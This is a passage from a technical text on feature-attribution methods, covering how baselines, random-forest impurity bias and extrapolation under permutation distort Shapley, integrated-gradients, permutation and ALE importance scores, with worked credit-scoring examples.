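| Baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Credit for x1 | Credit for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
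| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts 0 for all three baselines, so the gap is 1 each time, yet x1 gets half, none or all of it. In the second row x1 gets nothing because the baseline already has x1 = 1. In any model, if a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, revealing it never changes v, so every term of its Shapley value is zero. A credit of zero can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the feature, or only that the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline.

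### Black pixels and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

For x1·x2 and the baseline (0, 0), the slope with respect to x1 is x2, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Each feature gets 0.5, as before. With the baseline (1, 0), the distance for x1 is zero, so x1 again gets 0 and x2 gets 1.

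For images, the features are pixel values and a common baseline is all black. A black pixel then has zero distance from the baseline and gets no credit, however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the method does not highlight the animal's black parts. Tabular data has the same problem. With a baseline of all zeros, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no credit, even though it would be fatal.

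*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes splitting a feature's attribution into two factors, its distance from the baseline and the model's average slope. Looking at each factor separately distinguishes a feature the model ignores from one whose value matches the baseline. For x1 and the baseline (1, 0), the distance is 0 but the average slope is 0.5, so the model does respond to x1.

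Other baselines have their own drawbacks. The image furthest from the input in every pixel ensures that no pixel equals its baseline value, but it contains a lot of information about the input and represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy gives more credit to fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, but averaging over many noise images mostly fixes this.

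No single baseline has come out best in benchmarks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored explanations of 500 ImageNet photographs (higher is better). Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. But a guided variant did best with the mean colour, and the paper's own spectral variant did best with black.

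The method's inventors advised choosing a baseline with a prediction near zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects this rule because some outputs, such as the coordinates of a box around an object, have no meaningful zero. The x1·x2 example is another reason to reject it, since all three baselines satisfy the rule but give the features different credit.

### Approved applicants or all applicants

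SHAP usually compares a prediction with a sample of inputs instead of a single one. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that the interventional credits for a sample are the average of the credits for each member used as a single baseline. Their example is a removals firm whose model recommends only men who are good lifters. This is x1·x2 again, with x1 for being male and x2 for lifting well. Among the firm's applicants, 10% are at (0, 0), 40% at (1, 0) and 50% at (1, 1). For a recommended man, the credits are

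being male: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05
lifting well: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

The formula treats the two features identically, but being male gets a tenth of the credit because 90% of applicants are men. The model rejects every woman, yet an auditor who saw only these numbers might conclude that sex hardly affects its decisions.

The choice of sample can also reverse a sign. Suppose another applicant at the bank has a loan amount of 1.2 and a prediction of 32 days, just over the limit.

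| Comparison sample | Average prediction | Credit for loan amount |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20 | +12 |
| Approved applicants | 17.1 | +14.9 |
| Declined applicants | 35.3 | −3.3 |

Each row is correct. The loan is large for an approved applicant but small for a declined one.

Merrick and Taly found that credit depended on the baseline in a model trained on Lending Club data. The model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, and Merrick and Taly assumed a cut-off that accepted only 15% of applications. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a credit of 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, nearly a third of the total, when the borrower was compared with accepted applicants. The number of recently opened accounts got the most credit in both comparisons. Someone who asks why they were turned down usually wants the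 second comparison. With the first, this borrower would have been told that three relevant features played no part.

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, explained one borrower's prediction against three baselines: all customers, those who repaid and those who defaulted. The results for all customers and for those who repaid were similar, with monthly income as the top feature, because most customers had repaid. Against defaulters, past late payments and the use of revolving credit mattered more, and the attribution for revolving credit changed sign. So the choice between using everyone or only the successful as the baseline matters most when success is rare, as with the 15% cut-off.

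By default, SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average one, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no input with the average prediction. If the bank codes declined as 1 and approved as 0, the average is about 0.16, an outcome that no applicant receives.

In discrimination audits, the choice of baseline affects who appears to be treated unusually. Suppose a hiring model subtracts 10 points from older candidates, who make up 30% of the pool. Measured against the average candidate, the credit for age is −7 for an older candidate and +3 for a younger one. Measured against a younger candidate, the credits are −10 and 0. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) prefers the second kind of baseline because a mean baseline could register a shift even for a decision that used no protected information. That reason doesn't hold for interventional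 credits, which are zero for any feature the model ignores. A better reason is that the mean baseline understates the 10-point penalty as 7.

### A choice to report, or an error?

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution rests on assumptions and that people should report the baseline along with the result. On this view, it is no more an error for an attribution to depend on its baseline than for a distance to depend on its starting point. This is right about the arithmetic, but the baseline is often a software default that nobody chose. If an applicant asks how they differ from people who got a loan, and the software compares them with everyone by default, it credits the wrong features for that question. Naming the sample in a footnote does not remove this attribution bias.

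Some baselines are hard to defend for any question. Merrick and Taly explained an income prediction using a baseline of inputs drawn uniformly from each feature's full range. Almost all the credit went to capital gains, which were zero for this person and for over 90% of the people in the data. Uniform draws almost never produce exactly zero, so the tool was comparing this person with an unrealistic population in which nearly everyone had capital gains.

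Reporting can also be too vague to help. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart disease dataset so that a partial dependence curve for the same model lost its clear upward trend, though each feature's distribution barely changed. The description "computed on patient data" would be true of both curves. An auditor needs the sample itself, or a rule for drawing it that the bank fixed before seeing the results.

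### Random forests and features with many values

No choice of baseline fixes the importance scores built into random forests. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows. Each split in a tree uses one feature to divide a group of cases in two, with the aim of making the parts purer. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one class. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when all cases belong to one class. A feature's impurity importance is the sum of the impurity reductions from every split on that feature, weighted by the number of cases and averaged over the trees.

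Suppose two of four borrowers paid late, and two features are pure noise. One is binary, with two borrowers on each side, and allows one split. The other has a different value for each borrower and allows three. The binary feature has a 1/3 chance of separating the late payers perfectly, which reduces the impurity by 0.5. Otherwise it doesn't reduce the impurity at all. The many-valued feature has the same chance of a perfect split, but failing that, it can still split off the borrower with the lowest or highest value, which reduces the impurity by 1/6. Its expected best reduction is 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the binary feature. The many-valued feature gives the larger reduction 6 times in 9, the binary feature does so 2 times in 9, and they tie once.

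The number of possible splits grows much faster for unordered categories. A feature with k categories allows 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 splits, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for twenty.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, impurity importance still strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In a similar simulation with 120 cases, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) found that many-valued noise features scored nearly three times as high as a binary one. Impurity importance also failed to pick out the binary feature when Strobl's team made it the only informative one, with a 30% chance of a positive outcome for one value and 70% for the other.

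They traced part of the problem to sampling rows with replacement, the usual way of giving each tree its own data. Duplicated rows exaggerate chance associations, especially for features with many categories. They recommended sampling without replacement and choosing splits with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories.

Deep trees make the bias worse because they contain many small groups like the four borrowers. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, simulated ten features, of which only one, a binary feature, was even weakly informative. In classification with trees of depth 3, its average importance rank was 4.1. At depth 10, it ranked last in all 100 runs.

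The forest itself splits on the noise, so the importance score is only part of the problem. In Strobl's simulation with the informative binary feature, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases and the corrected forest 34%, when the best possible error rate was 30%. Impurity importance fairly records how the trees reduced impurity in their training data, but it is biased as a measure of which features help to predict.

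### Do other scores computed on training data share the fault?

Held-out data can partly correct this bias. Zhou and Hooker compare impurity importance to grading a model on its training data. They replace the Gini index 1 − Σp² with 1 − Σp·p′, where p is a class's share in the training data and p′ its share in held-out data. Suppose the noise feature has split the four borrowers perfectly. The ordinary index falls by 0.5. Among new borrowers, both sides of the split are still half late payers, so the corrected index stays at 0.5 and the reduction is 0. In the ten-feature simulation, this correction improved the informative feature's average rank at depth 10 from 10 to 1.7.

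Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a different correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original score. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) also uses held-out rows, and derives an upper bound on the importance of noise features. This bound rises with tree depth and falls as the minimum leaf size increases.

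Permutation importance has no built-in preference for features with many splits, but it can still assign high importance to memorised noise when computed on training data. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a random forest predicts who survived the Titanic from real features and two random ones. Its accuracy is 100% on the training data and 81% on test data. Both random features have near-zero importance on the test data but much higher importance on the training data. Requiring at least 20 passengers per leaf cuts the training accuracy to 81% and lowers the importance of the random features.

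Permutation importance can depend on how many categories a feature has, even when it is measured on rows left out of each tree. In Strobl's simulations, it averaged close to zero for noise features but varied more for those with many categories. When the binary feature was only weakly informative (45% against 55%), the standard forest ranked it first in 19% of runs, no better than picking one of the five features at random.

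SHAP has another form of this problem. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports that SHAP values are biased when they include rows that the trees trained on. Some of the bias remains with new rows, because SHAP does not use the outcomes, and a split on memorised noise also changes the predictions for new applicants. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) check how much evidence supports each leaf by adding a few imaginary cases of unknown class. With one extra case, the share of late payers is between 0.33 and 0.34 in a leaf with 20 late payers out of 60, but between 0.67 and 1 in a leaf with 2 out of 2. Credit that depends on tiny leaves therefore gets a wide interval, and Zhu's team use these intervals to reduce the credit of uninformative features.

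### Position and word preferences in text

In text, a feature's type includes the word's identity and its position. Kamp and colleagues tested both in their random punctuation experiments. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with its 2024 successor ModernBERT, and trained each on 8,000 strings of 20 symbols with ten random seeds. For each of 1,000 test strings, six attribution methods picked the most important symbol. The team then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the picks were from an even spread over positions.

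On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient method favoured the start of the string and scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. On strings of distinct punctuation marks, ModernBERT had a lower average position bias than BERT (0.06 against 0.30) but a higher bias towards particular marks (0.29 against 0.19).

Kamp's team also joined three real sentences that each expressed a cause, in all six possible orders, so every sentence appeared twice in each position. If the strongest causal phrase decides the prediction, an unbiased method should pick each position a third of the time. For BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, and this bias was stronger for texts with no causal sentences.

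Uneven credit does not prove that the method is at fault. A classifier trained on random labels may actually respond more to its first symbol. Kamp's team blame the methods because they give different results for the same model, but a gradient and an integrated gradient measure different things, so both could be accurate. It is safer to conclude that a preference for the first or last words can appear even when those words carry no useful signal.

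### Testing with baselines, noise and shuffled labels

Recomputing an explanation with several baselines, each defensible to the person asking, shows whether it depends on the baseline. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) lists some for declined loans: an applicant with near-perfect values (the common practice), an applicant with typical values, or the nearest point at which the bank would approve. The nearest point shows the smallest change that would lead to approval, but it differs for each applicant. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) compares each applicant with a sample of similar cases that got the other decision. If the top feature is the same under all of these baselines, that result does not depend on which one is used. If it changes, the bank has to decide which question it is answering.

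Looking at the individual comparisons behind a SHAP average also helps. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative credits cancelled out, yet it had the largest credit, positive or negative, in over 60% of the single comparisons. The average is less precise when the sample is small. Its 95% interval is the average ± 1.96 × SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the single-comparison credits and N is their number. The interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15 with 100 comparison inputs and from 0 to 5 with the full test set.

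To check quickly whether an importance measure favours features with many distinct values, one can add a column of random numbers, retrain the model and see where the column ranks. Zhou and Hooker did this with census data, and impurity importance ranked the random column third of 14 features. Such a result discredits the ranking, but it doesn't show that every feature below the random column is useless, because an informative binary feature can still rank below continuous noise. It is fairer to compare each feature with a shuffled copy of its own column, which has the same values but no relation to the outcome.

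To test all the features at once, one shuffles the outcome column, retrains the model in the same way, records every feature's importance and repeats this, say, 99 times. Each feature's results form a null distribution, which shows the importance it gets when there is nothing to learn. If the real importance exceeds all 99 values, the p-value is 1/100. Because each feature is compared with its own null distribution, a feature with many values no longer has an advantage. Altmann and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in 2010, which Molnar and colleagues cite as early work on the uncertainty of importance scores.

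With impurity importance, the shuffled-label test can miss weak features. If the two classes are equally common and every tree grows until its leaves are pure, the importances always add up to 0.5. Suppose one strong feature accounts for 0.4 in the real model. The other features share the remaining 0.1, but they share much more in the shuffled runs, so a weak but useful feature may not stand out.

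Training on random labels can also reveal a problem with the explanation tool itself. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment that trained image classifiers on real and on random labels. For a handwritten zero, most attribution methods produced very similar pictures for both networks, although the one trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits. Such pictures are therefore weak evidence of what a network learned from the real labels.

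## Extrapolation: querying a model on inputs unlike its training data

Permutation importance shuffles a feature column, which creates applicants who never existed, and its score includes the model's predictions for them. Shuffling the outcome column instead changes which applicants are labeled as late payers but leaves their features intact.

Extrapolation means querying a model on inputs unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey define it as querying outside the support of the training data, which is the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring. Under a normal distribution, every combination of values has some chance, however small, so in practice the definition must be stricter. One option is to choose a region that contains nearly all real rows, say 99.7%, and count any input outside it as extrapolation. An input can fall outside this region even if each of its values is ordinary,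 because the combination may be unusual.

### How shuffling breaks up real combinations

In the credit example, the gap between monthly repayment and loan amount, x2 − x1, gives a simple region of this kind. Both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, so the gap has variance 1 + 1 − 2·0.95 = 0.1 and standard deviation 0.32. For 99.7% of real applicants, the gap is within three standard deviations of zero, or between about −0.95 and 0.95. Shuffling x2 removes the correlation, which raises the variance of the gap to 2 and its standard deviation to 1.41. About half of the shuffled rows then fall outside this range. Each column still contains the same values, so checking the columns one at a time will not reveal the problem.

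Some shuffled rows are impossible, not just unusual. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from astronomy, where one feature is the logarithm of an image's size divided by its width times its length. Shuffling the widths makes this feature inconsistent with the size, width and length in the same row.

Extrapolation can happen even when features are independent. Molnar and colleagues point out that many tools vary a feature over an equally spaced grid. If most incomes are below $100,000 and one is $1 million, most of the grid falls where there are no borrowers. They recommend using quantiles or values drawn from the data instead.

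### Two models that differ only off the data

Suppose the target is x1 itself, and consider two models:

f = x1
g = x1, plus 5 whenever the gap between x1 and x2 is larger than 1 in either direction

The gap is that large for only 0.16% of real applicants, so the models agree on the other 99.8%. A test set of 500 applicants has a 46% chance of containing no row on which they differ. Shuffling x2 raises the share of rows with a gap larger than 1 to 48%. An extra 5 adds 25 to a row's squared error, which gives the following averages.

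| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on real rows | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mean squared error after shuffling x2 | 0 | 12 |
| Mean squared error after shuffling x1 | 2 | 14 |

The permutation importance of x2 is therefore 0 in f and about 12 in g. In g, x2 looks almost as important as x1, although ignoring it would barely reduce accuracy on real applicants. Its importance comes from how g behaves on inputs that almost never occur in real data. Partial dependence plots and interventional Shapley values also evaluate the model on such inputs, so they can have the same problem.

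### The simulations of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou

The model g is artificial, but ordinary training can produce similar behaviour. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, generated outcomes from ten features:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that x1 and x2 had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. For each setting the team generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times.

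With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features in the order of their weights for all three models. With the correlation at 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, though all five have the same weight, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regression still gave the right order, because its average permutation importance for a feature is twice the squared weight times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. The large errors in this experiment therefore occurred only when the features were correlated and the model was flexible.

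In a second experiment, the team lowered the weights of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and tried samples of 100 to 5,000 rows. Larger samples eliminated the error when the correlation was low, but only reduced it when the correlation was high. At high correlation, the average rank of x1 and x2, counting up from the least important feature, never fell below 5, although their weights imply a rank of 4.

To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues simplified the outcome to x1 plus noise, so that x2 was irrelevant, and trained 100 forests on 200 rows each. The forests' predictions correctly followed x1 where there were real rows, but depended on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to an area with data. For a shuffled row with x1 = 0.9 and x2 =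 0.1, some trees use a leaf that extends to rows where both features are high, and predict about 0.9. Others use a leaf that extends to rows where both are low, and predict about 0.1. If the trees are evenly divided, the forest predicts about 0.5, and the change is attributed to x2 even though it is irrelevant.

The predictions of 100 neural networks trained on the same kind of data varied much more away from the real rows than near them. This random variation increases the squared error after shuffling, so it also looks like importance.

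*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test and again found inflated importance for x1 and x2 in random forests. But in neural networks, the two features had about the same importance as when all features were independent. These networks explained 99% of the variation in new data, and the true relationship was linear in every feature. A network that has learned a nearly linear relationship can extend it correctly into regions without training data. The 2019 result therefore doesn't apply to every neural network, because how badly one extrapolates depends on the network and the task.

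The Boston Housing data, with 506 neighbourhoods and 13 features, produced much larger errors. Borgonovo's team fitted a linear regression with a product term for every pair of features. The model explained about 92% of the variation in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so predicting the average value everywhere would have been far more accurate than the model was on the shuffled rows. When the team restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. For the crime rate, it fell from about 95 to 0.65.

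SHAP had the same problem with this model. For a house worth $8,800, with a predicted value of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate. One of the queries used to compute that attribution had returned a value of minus $1 million.

The random forest was much less affected on the housing data, even though forests had done worst in the simulation. A forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes, whereas product terms can grow without limit when two features take values that never occur together. In the simulation, though, several features had similar weights, so a modest bias was enough to change the ranking.

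### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value with one that fits the other features in the row. In 2008, Strobl's team proposed a version for random forests that shuffles a feature only among rows that are similar in the features related to it. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes another version, which predicts the feature from all the others and adds the prediction error from another row, chosen at random. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this version can still produce values outside the data, such as a negative value for a feature that runs from 0 to 1. They therefore transform each feature so that its values follow a bell curve, swap the prediction errors on that scale and convert back, which keeps every value within its observed range.

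For both f and g, conditional permutation gives x2 an importance of 0, because the new rows have the same distribution as real ones. But it also changes the importance of x1. In f, this falls from 2 under ordinary shuffling to 2·(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.2, because the loan amount varies little for a given repayment.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this reduction as serious as extrapolation. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 1 to each of two features with a correlation of 0.95, and 0.35 to an independent third feature. If all three have the same spread, conditional permutation ranks the third feature first.

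In the bank's own model, loan amount has an importance of 190 under ordinary shuffling but a conditional importance of 0. Actual lateness depends only on the monthly repayment, so once the repayment is known, any plausible loan amount predicts lateness as well as the true one. Monthly repayment also gets 0, because the model's formula ignores it. According to Molnar and colleagues, a feature has conditional importance only if the model uses it and it adds information that the other features lack. Loan amount meets only the first condition, and monthly repayment meets only the second.

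Users can choose a measure between ordinary shuffling and full conditional permutation. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* adds a threshold that sets how close the measure is to ordinary shuffling. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) lets the user choose which features the new values must fit, from none (ordinary shuffling) to all the others (full conditional permutation). Every version except ordinary shuffling needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and these estimates can differ. On the housing data, a second method, which generates artificial copies of the features, left the importance of the zoning feature at 54 instead of 0.72.

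### Dropping a feature and retraining

Another way to avoid extrapolation is to remove the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy drops. Both models then make predictions only for real rows. The result measures how much the feature helps in training, not how the existing model uses it. If the bank drops loan amount, retraining can produce the better formula 20 + 10·x2, and the error falls from 110 to 100. Loan amount therefore gets an importance of −10, even though it is the only feature in the original model.

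Hooker and colleagues prove that retraining and conditional permutation measure the same thing, up to a constant factor, if the error is squared and the model correctly predicts the average outcome. The bank's model doesn't predict that average correctly, so loan amount gets −10 from one method and 0 from the other.

Some researchers shuffle the feature before retraining instead of removing it, which keeps the number of features the same. This can make useless features look important. Hooker's team added noise features that were correlated with the original ten but contained no further information about the outcome. A significance test at the 5% level should have flagged the noise as useful in about 5% of runs. With shuffled replacements, the rate was often far higher, especially when there were many noise features. With conditional replacements, which kept the correlations, it was about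 5%. The team therefore recommend drawing conditional replacements and then retraining.

They also compared methods on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. They present this as a practical example of how misleading shuffling can be. But the dataset also records how warm it felt, which is nearly the same information, so a retrained model could predict well without temperature even if the original forest relied on it heavily. The comparison shows that the two measures differ, but not how much of the difference is due to extrapolation.

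### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence plots need a different fix. Plotting the average prediction for real applicants at each level of a feature would mix in the effects of correlated features. For the bank's model, the plot for monthly repayment would rise by 9.5 days per unit, even though the formula does not use repayment.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects, or ALE, to avoid both problems. ALE averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

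ALE(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z ] dz − constant

The integral runs from the feature's lowest value to x, and the constant makes the curve average zero. To estimate the curve, the method divides the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows. For each row, it takes the prediction with the feature set to the upper edge of the row's interval and subtracts the prediction with the feature set to the lower edge. The other features stay unchanged, and the feature itself moves by no more than the interval's width. The method then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right.

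With narrow intervals, the ALE curve for x2 in model g is almost flat, rising by less than 0.1 between an average repayment and a repayment of 2. The partial dependence curve rises from 1.6 to 4.2 over the same range. For the bank's model, ALE gives the correct slopes of 10 for loan amount and 0 for monthly repayment.

ALE curves are harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose the model is x1·x2 and the two features have a correlation of 0.95. For any one applicant, changing x1 moves the prediction along a straight line with slope x2. Among real applicants, x2 averages 0.95·x1, so the ALE curve is the parabola 0.475·x1² minus a constant. The curve correctly averages the local changes, but no applicant's prediction follows it. Molnar and colleagues also mention this criticism.

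Zhu and Apley use the variance of the ALE curve as an importance score. They also developed a version that includes interactions. In their tests, it gave rankings similar to those from shuffling and Shapley values when the model extrapolated well, and more reliable rankings when it didn't. Each method's scores for the bank's model are given below in squared days.

| Method | What it measures | Loan amount | Monthly repayment |
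|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | Loss of accuracy when a random applicant's value replaces the real one | 190 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | Loss of accuracy when the new value must fit the applicant's other feature | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping and retraining | Loss of accuracy if training never had the feature | −10 | 0 |
| Variance of the ALE curve | How much the prediction varies with the feature | 100 | 0 |

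Researchers disagree about how to measure the importance of correlated features. In the ten-feature simulation, shuffling x1 in the true formula gives it an importance of 0.167 whatever the correlation, but its conditional importance is 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9. Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the correct value. Their own ALE-based score ranked x1 and x2 equal to x3, x4 and x5, which is too high by their standard but correct by Zhu and Apley's. Under Zhu and Apley's standard, a feature's importance in a linear model should depend only on its own weight and spread.

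Shuffling correlated features as a group avoids much of this dispute. If we shuffle loan amount and monthly repayment together, each pair of values still comes from a real applicant. The pair then has an importance of 2 in both f and g, though this hides how the importance is split between the two features, as grouping Shapley credit does.

### When off-data behaviour matters

Ordinary shuffling can be defended on the grounds that a model's predictions outside the data are part of the model too. Model g uses x2, and conditional permutation doesn't detect this. Molnar and colleagues accept extrapolation as the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model responds outside the data, in line with Chen and colleagues' view that the method should fit the question. Hooker and colleagues also limit their criticism to importance as an estimate of the true relationship between features and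 outcome, which they contrast with a "model audit" that describes a fitted model as it is. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, more bluntly called the methods flawed.

An auditor has good reasons to look at unusual inputs. If the bank starts to offer much longer terms, large loans with small repayments will become common, and g will add 5 to many of those predictions. Zhu and Apley make a similar point about correlations that may not last. Even among today's applicants, the rule in g affects about 1,600 in a million, so an audit limited to typical rows could miss a serious error for a small group.

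But an importance of 12 isn't a good summary for the auditor either. It averages over shuffled data in which 48% of applicants have a large gap, when the true figure is 0.16%. An auditor needs to know how much the prediction changes and how many people it affects. For g, the prediction changes by 5 for 0.16% of applicants, and neither the 12 from shuffling nor the 0 from conditional permutation shows this. Ordinary shuffling is useful for discovering that a model responds to a feature, but its score is a poor measure of how much that response matters for real people.

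Off-data queries can also miss a dependence that affects everyone. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports that people can build models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real cases but look fair to tools that query them off the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) instead estimates credit from data and predictions, without querying the model. Because it makes no queries, it can't extrapolate the model, but it would also have almost no way to distinguish f from g.

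### Detecting extrapolation

A direct check is to train a classifier to distinguish perturbed rows from real ones.

1. Take real rows that the model did not train on and make one perturbed copy of each, using the explanation tool's own procedure.
2. Label the real rows 0 and the copies 1. Divide them into a training part and a test part, keeping each row and its copy together.
3. Train a classifier that can detect interactions, such as boosted trees, to predict the label from the features.
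4. Measure its accuracy on the test part. A score of 50% means that it can't tell the rows apart, and a score near 100% means that almost all the perturbed rows are recognisably artificial.

For the bank's applicants with shuffled repayments, the best possible accuracy is about 81%, because some shuffled rows look real by chance. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be only about 53%. A plain logistic regression would score 50% even at a correlation of 0.95, because shuffling doesn't change the values in either column and the model can't use how they are paired. A score of 50% is therefore reassuring only if the classifier is flexible and has enough data.

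The same test can check whether a fix works. Sarpong and Commey warn that keeping perturbations close to the data requires an extra model, which someone has to validate. If the classifier can easily tell a conditional sampler's rows from real ones, the sampler isn't working well, unless the classifier has only picked up something harmless, such as values with too many decimal places.

One can also put all features on the same scale and compare how far perturbed rows and real test rows are from their nearest training rows. If 99% of the test rows are within some distance of a training row but half the perturbed rows are not, the tool is extrapolating heavily.

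*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a version for random forests. It measures the average distance from a shuffled row to the training rows in the same leaves, which determine its prediction. Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so the method adds a column of random numbers before training. A significance test then compares the distances after shuffling each feature with those after shuffling the random column.

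The test was tried on simulated data with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for those two were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same angle, which have zero correlation but depend strongly on each other. With a correlation of 0.25, the results were unclear, but the importance scores were only slightly inflated.

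Foote and Krizanc judge inflation by comparing ordinary importance with conditional importance, which overstates the harm from extrapolation. Even for the true formula, where extrapolation causes no error, a feature with a correlation of 0.75 has an ordinary importance of 2 but a conditional importance of 0.88. The p-values from their test are good evidence that extrapolation occurred, but the test fails when there are many features and few rows, because all distances become similar. In simulations with up to 250 features and 150 rows or fewer, it could no longer tell dependent features from independent ones. They suggest combining features into a few groups before testing.

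Extrapolation can be harmless, as it is with the bank's linear formula, and neither the classifier nor the distances show whether the model's predictions are wrong. To check the predictions, one can retrain the model several times, with new random seeds or resampled training rows, and compare how much the versions disagree on real and perturbed rows. If training sometimes produced f and sometimes g, their typical difference (root mean square) would be 0.2 on real rows and 3.5 on shuffled ones. An importance score that depends on which version the bank kept is poor evidence about the borrowers.

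Agreement between retrained models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all make the same mistake. In Hooker and colleagues' simulation, the forests were consistently wrong in the empty corners, so retraining might not have revealed the problem. Comparing the forest with a different type of model, such as a linear regression of similar accuracy, would have been more informative.

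Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the distribution of predictions for real and perturbed rows together. This takes little extra work, because the explanation tool has already computed the predictions. The plot would immediately reveal a predicted house price of minus $1 million. But it can't reveal that kind of error in a random forest, because a random forest's predictions always stay within the range of the training outcomes.

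## How LIME's sampling and weighting shape its explanation

LIME also queries the model on invented rows, then fits a simple surrogate to the predictions and reports the surrogate's weights. A weight can be wrong because LIME queried the wrong rows, counted distant rows too heavily, or used a surrogate too simple for the model. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that a surrogate can misdescribe the model even when the sampling is good.

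### Tabular LIME step by step

The defaults below come from LIME's documentation and from *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's source file for tabular data. The example is the declined applicant, whose features are both 2 and whose prediction is 40 days.

1. **Discretise.** LIME cuts each numerical feature at its quartiles in the training data, which gives four bins. Both of the applicant's values fall in the top bin, which starts at 0.67.
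2. **Draw perturbations.** LIME makes 5,000 rows. For each feature separately, it picks a bin at random, in proportion to how many training rows the bin holds, and then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. **Query the model.** The model makes a prediction for every row.
4. **Weight the rows.** LIME recodes each value as 1 if it is in the same bin as the applicant's value and 0 if it isn't. A row with m zeros gets the weight √exp(−m/w²). Here w is the kernel width, which is 0.75·√d for d features.
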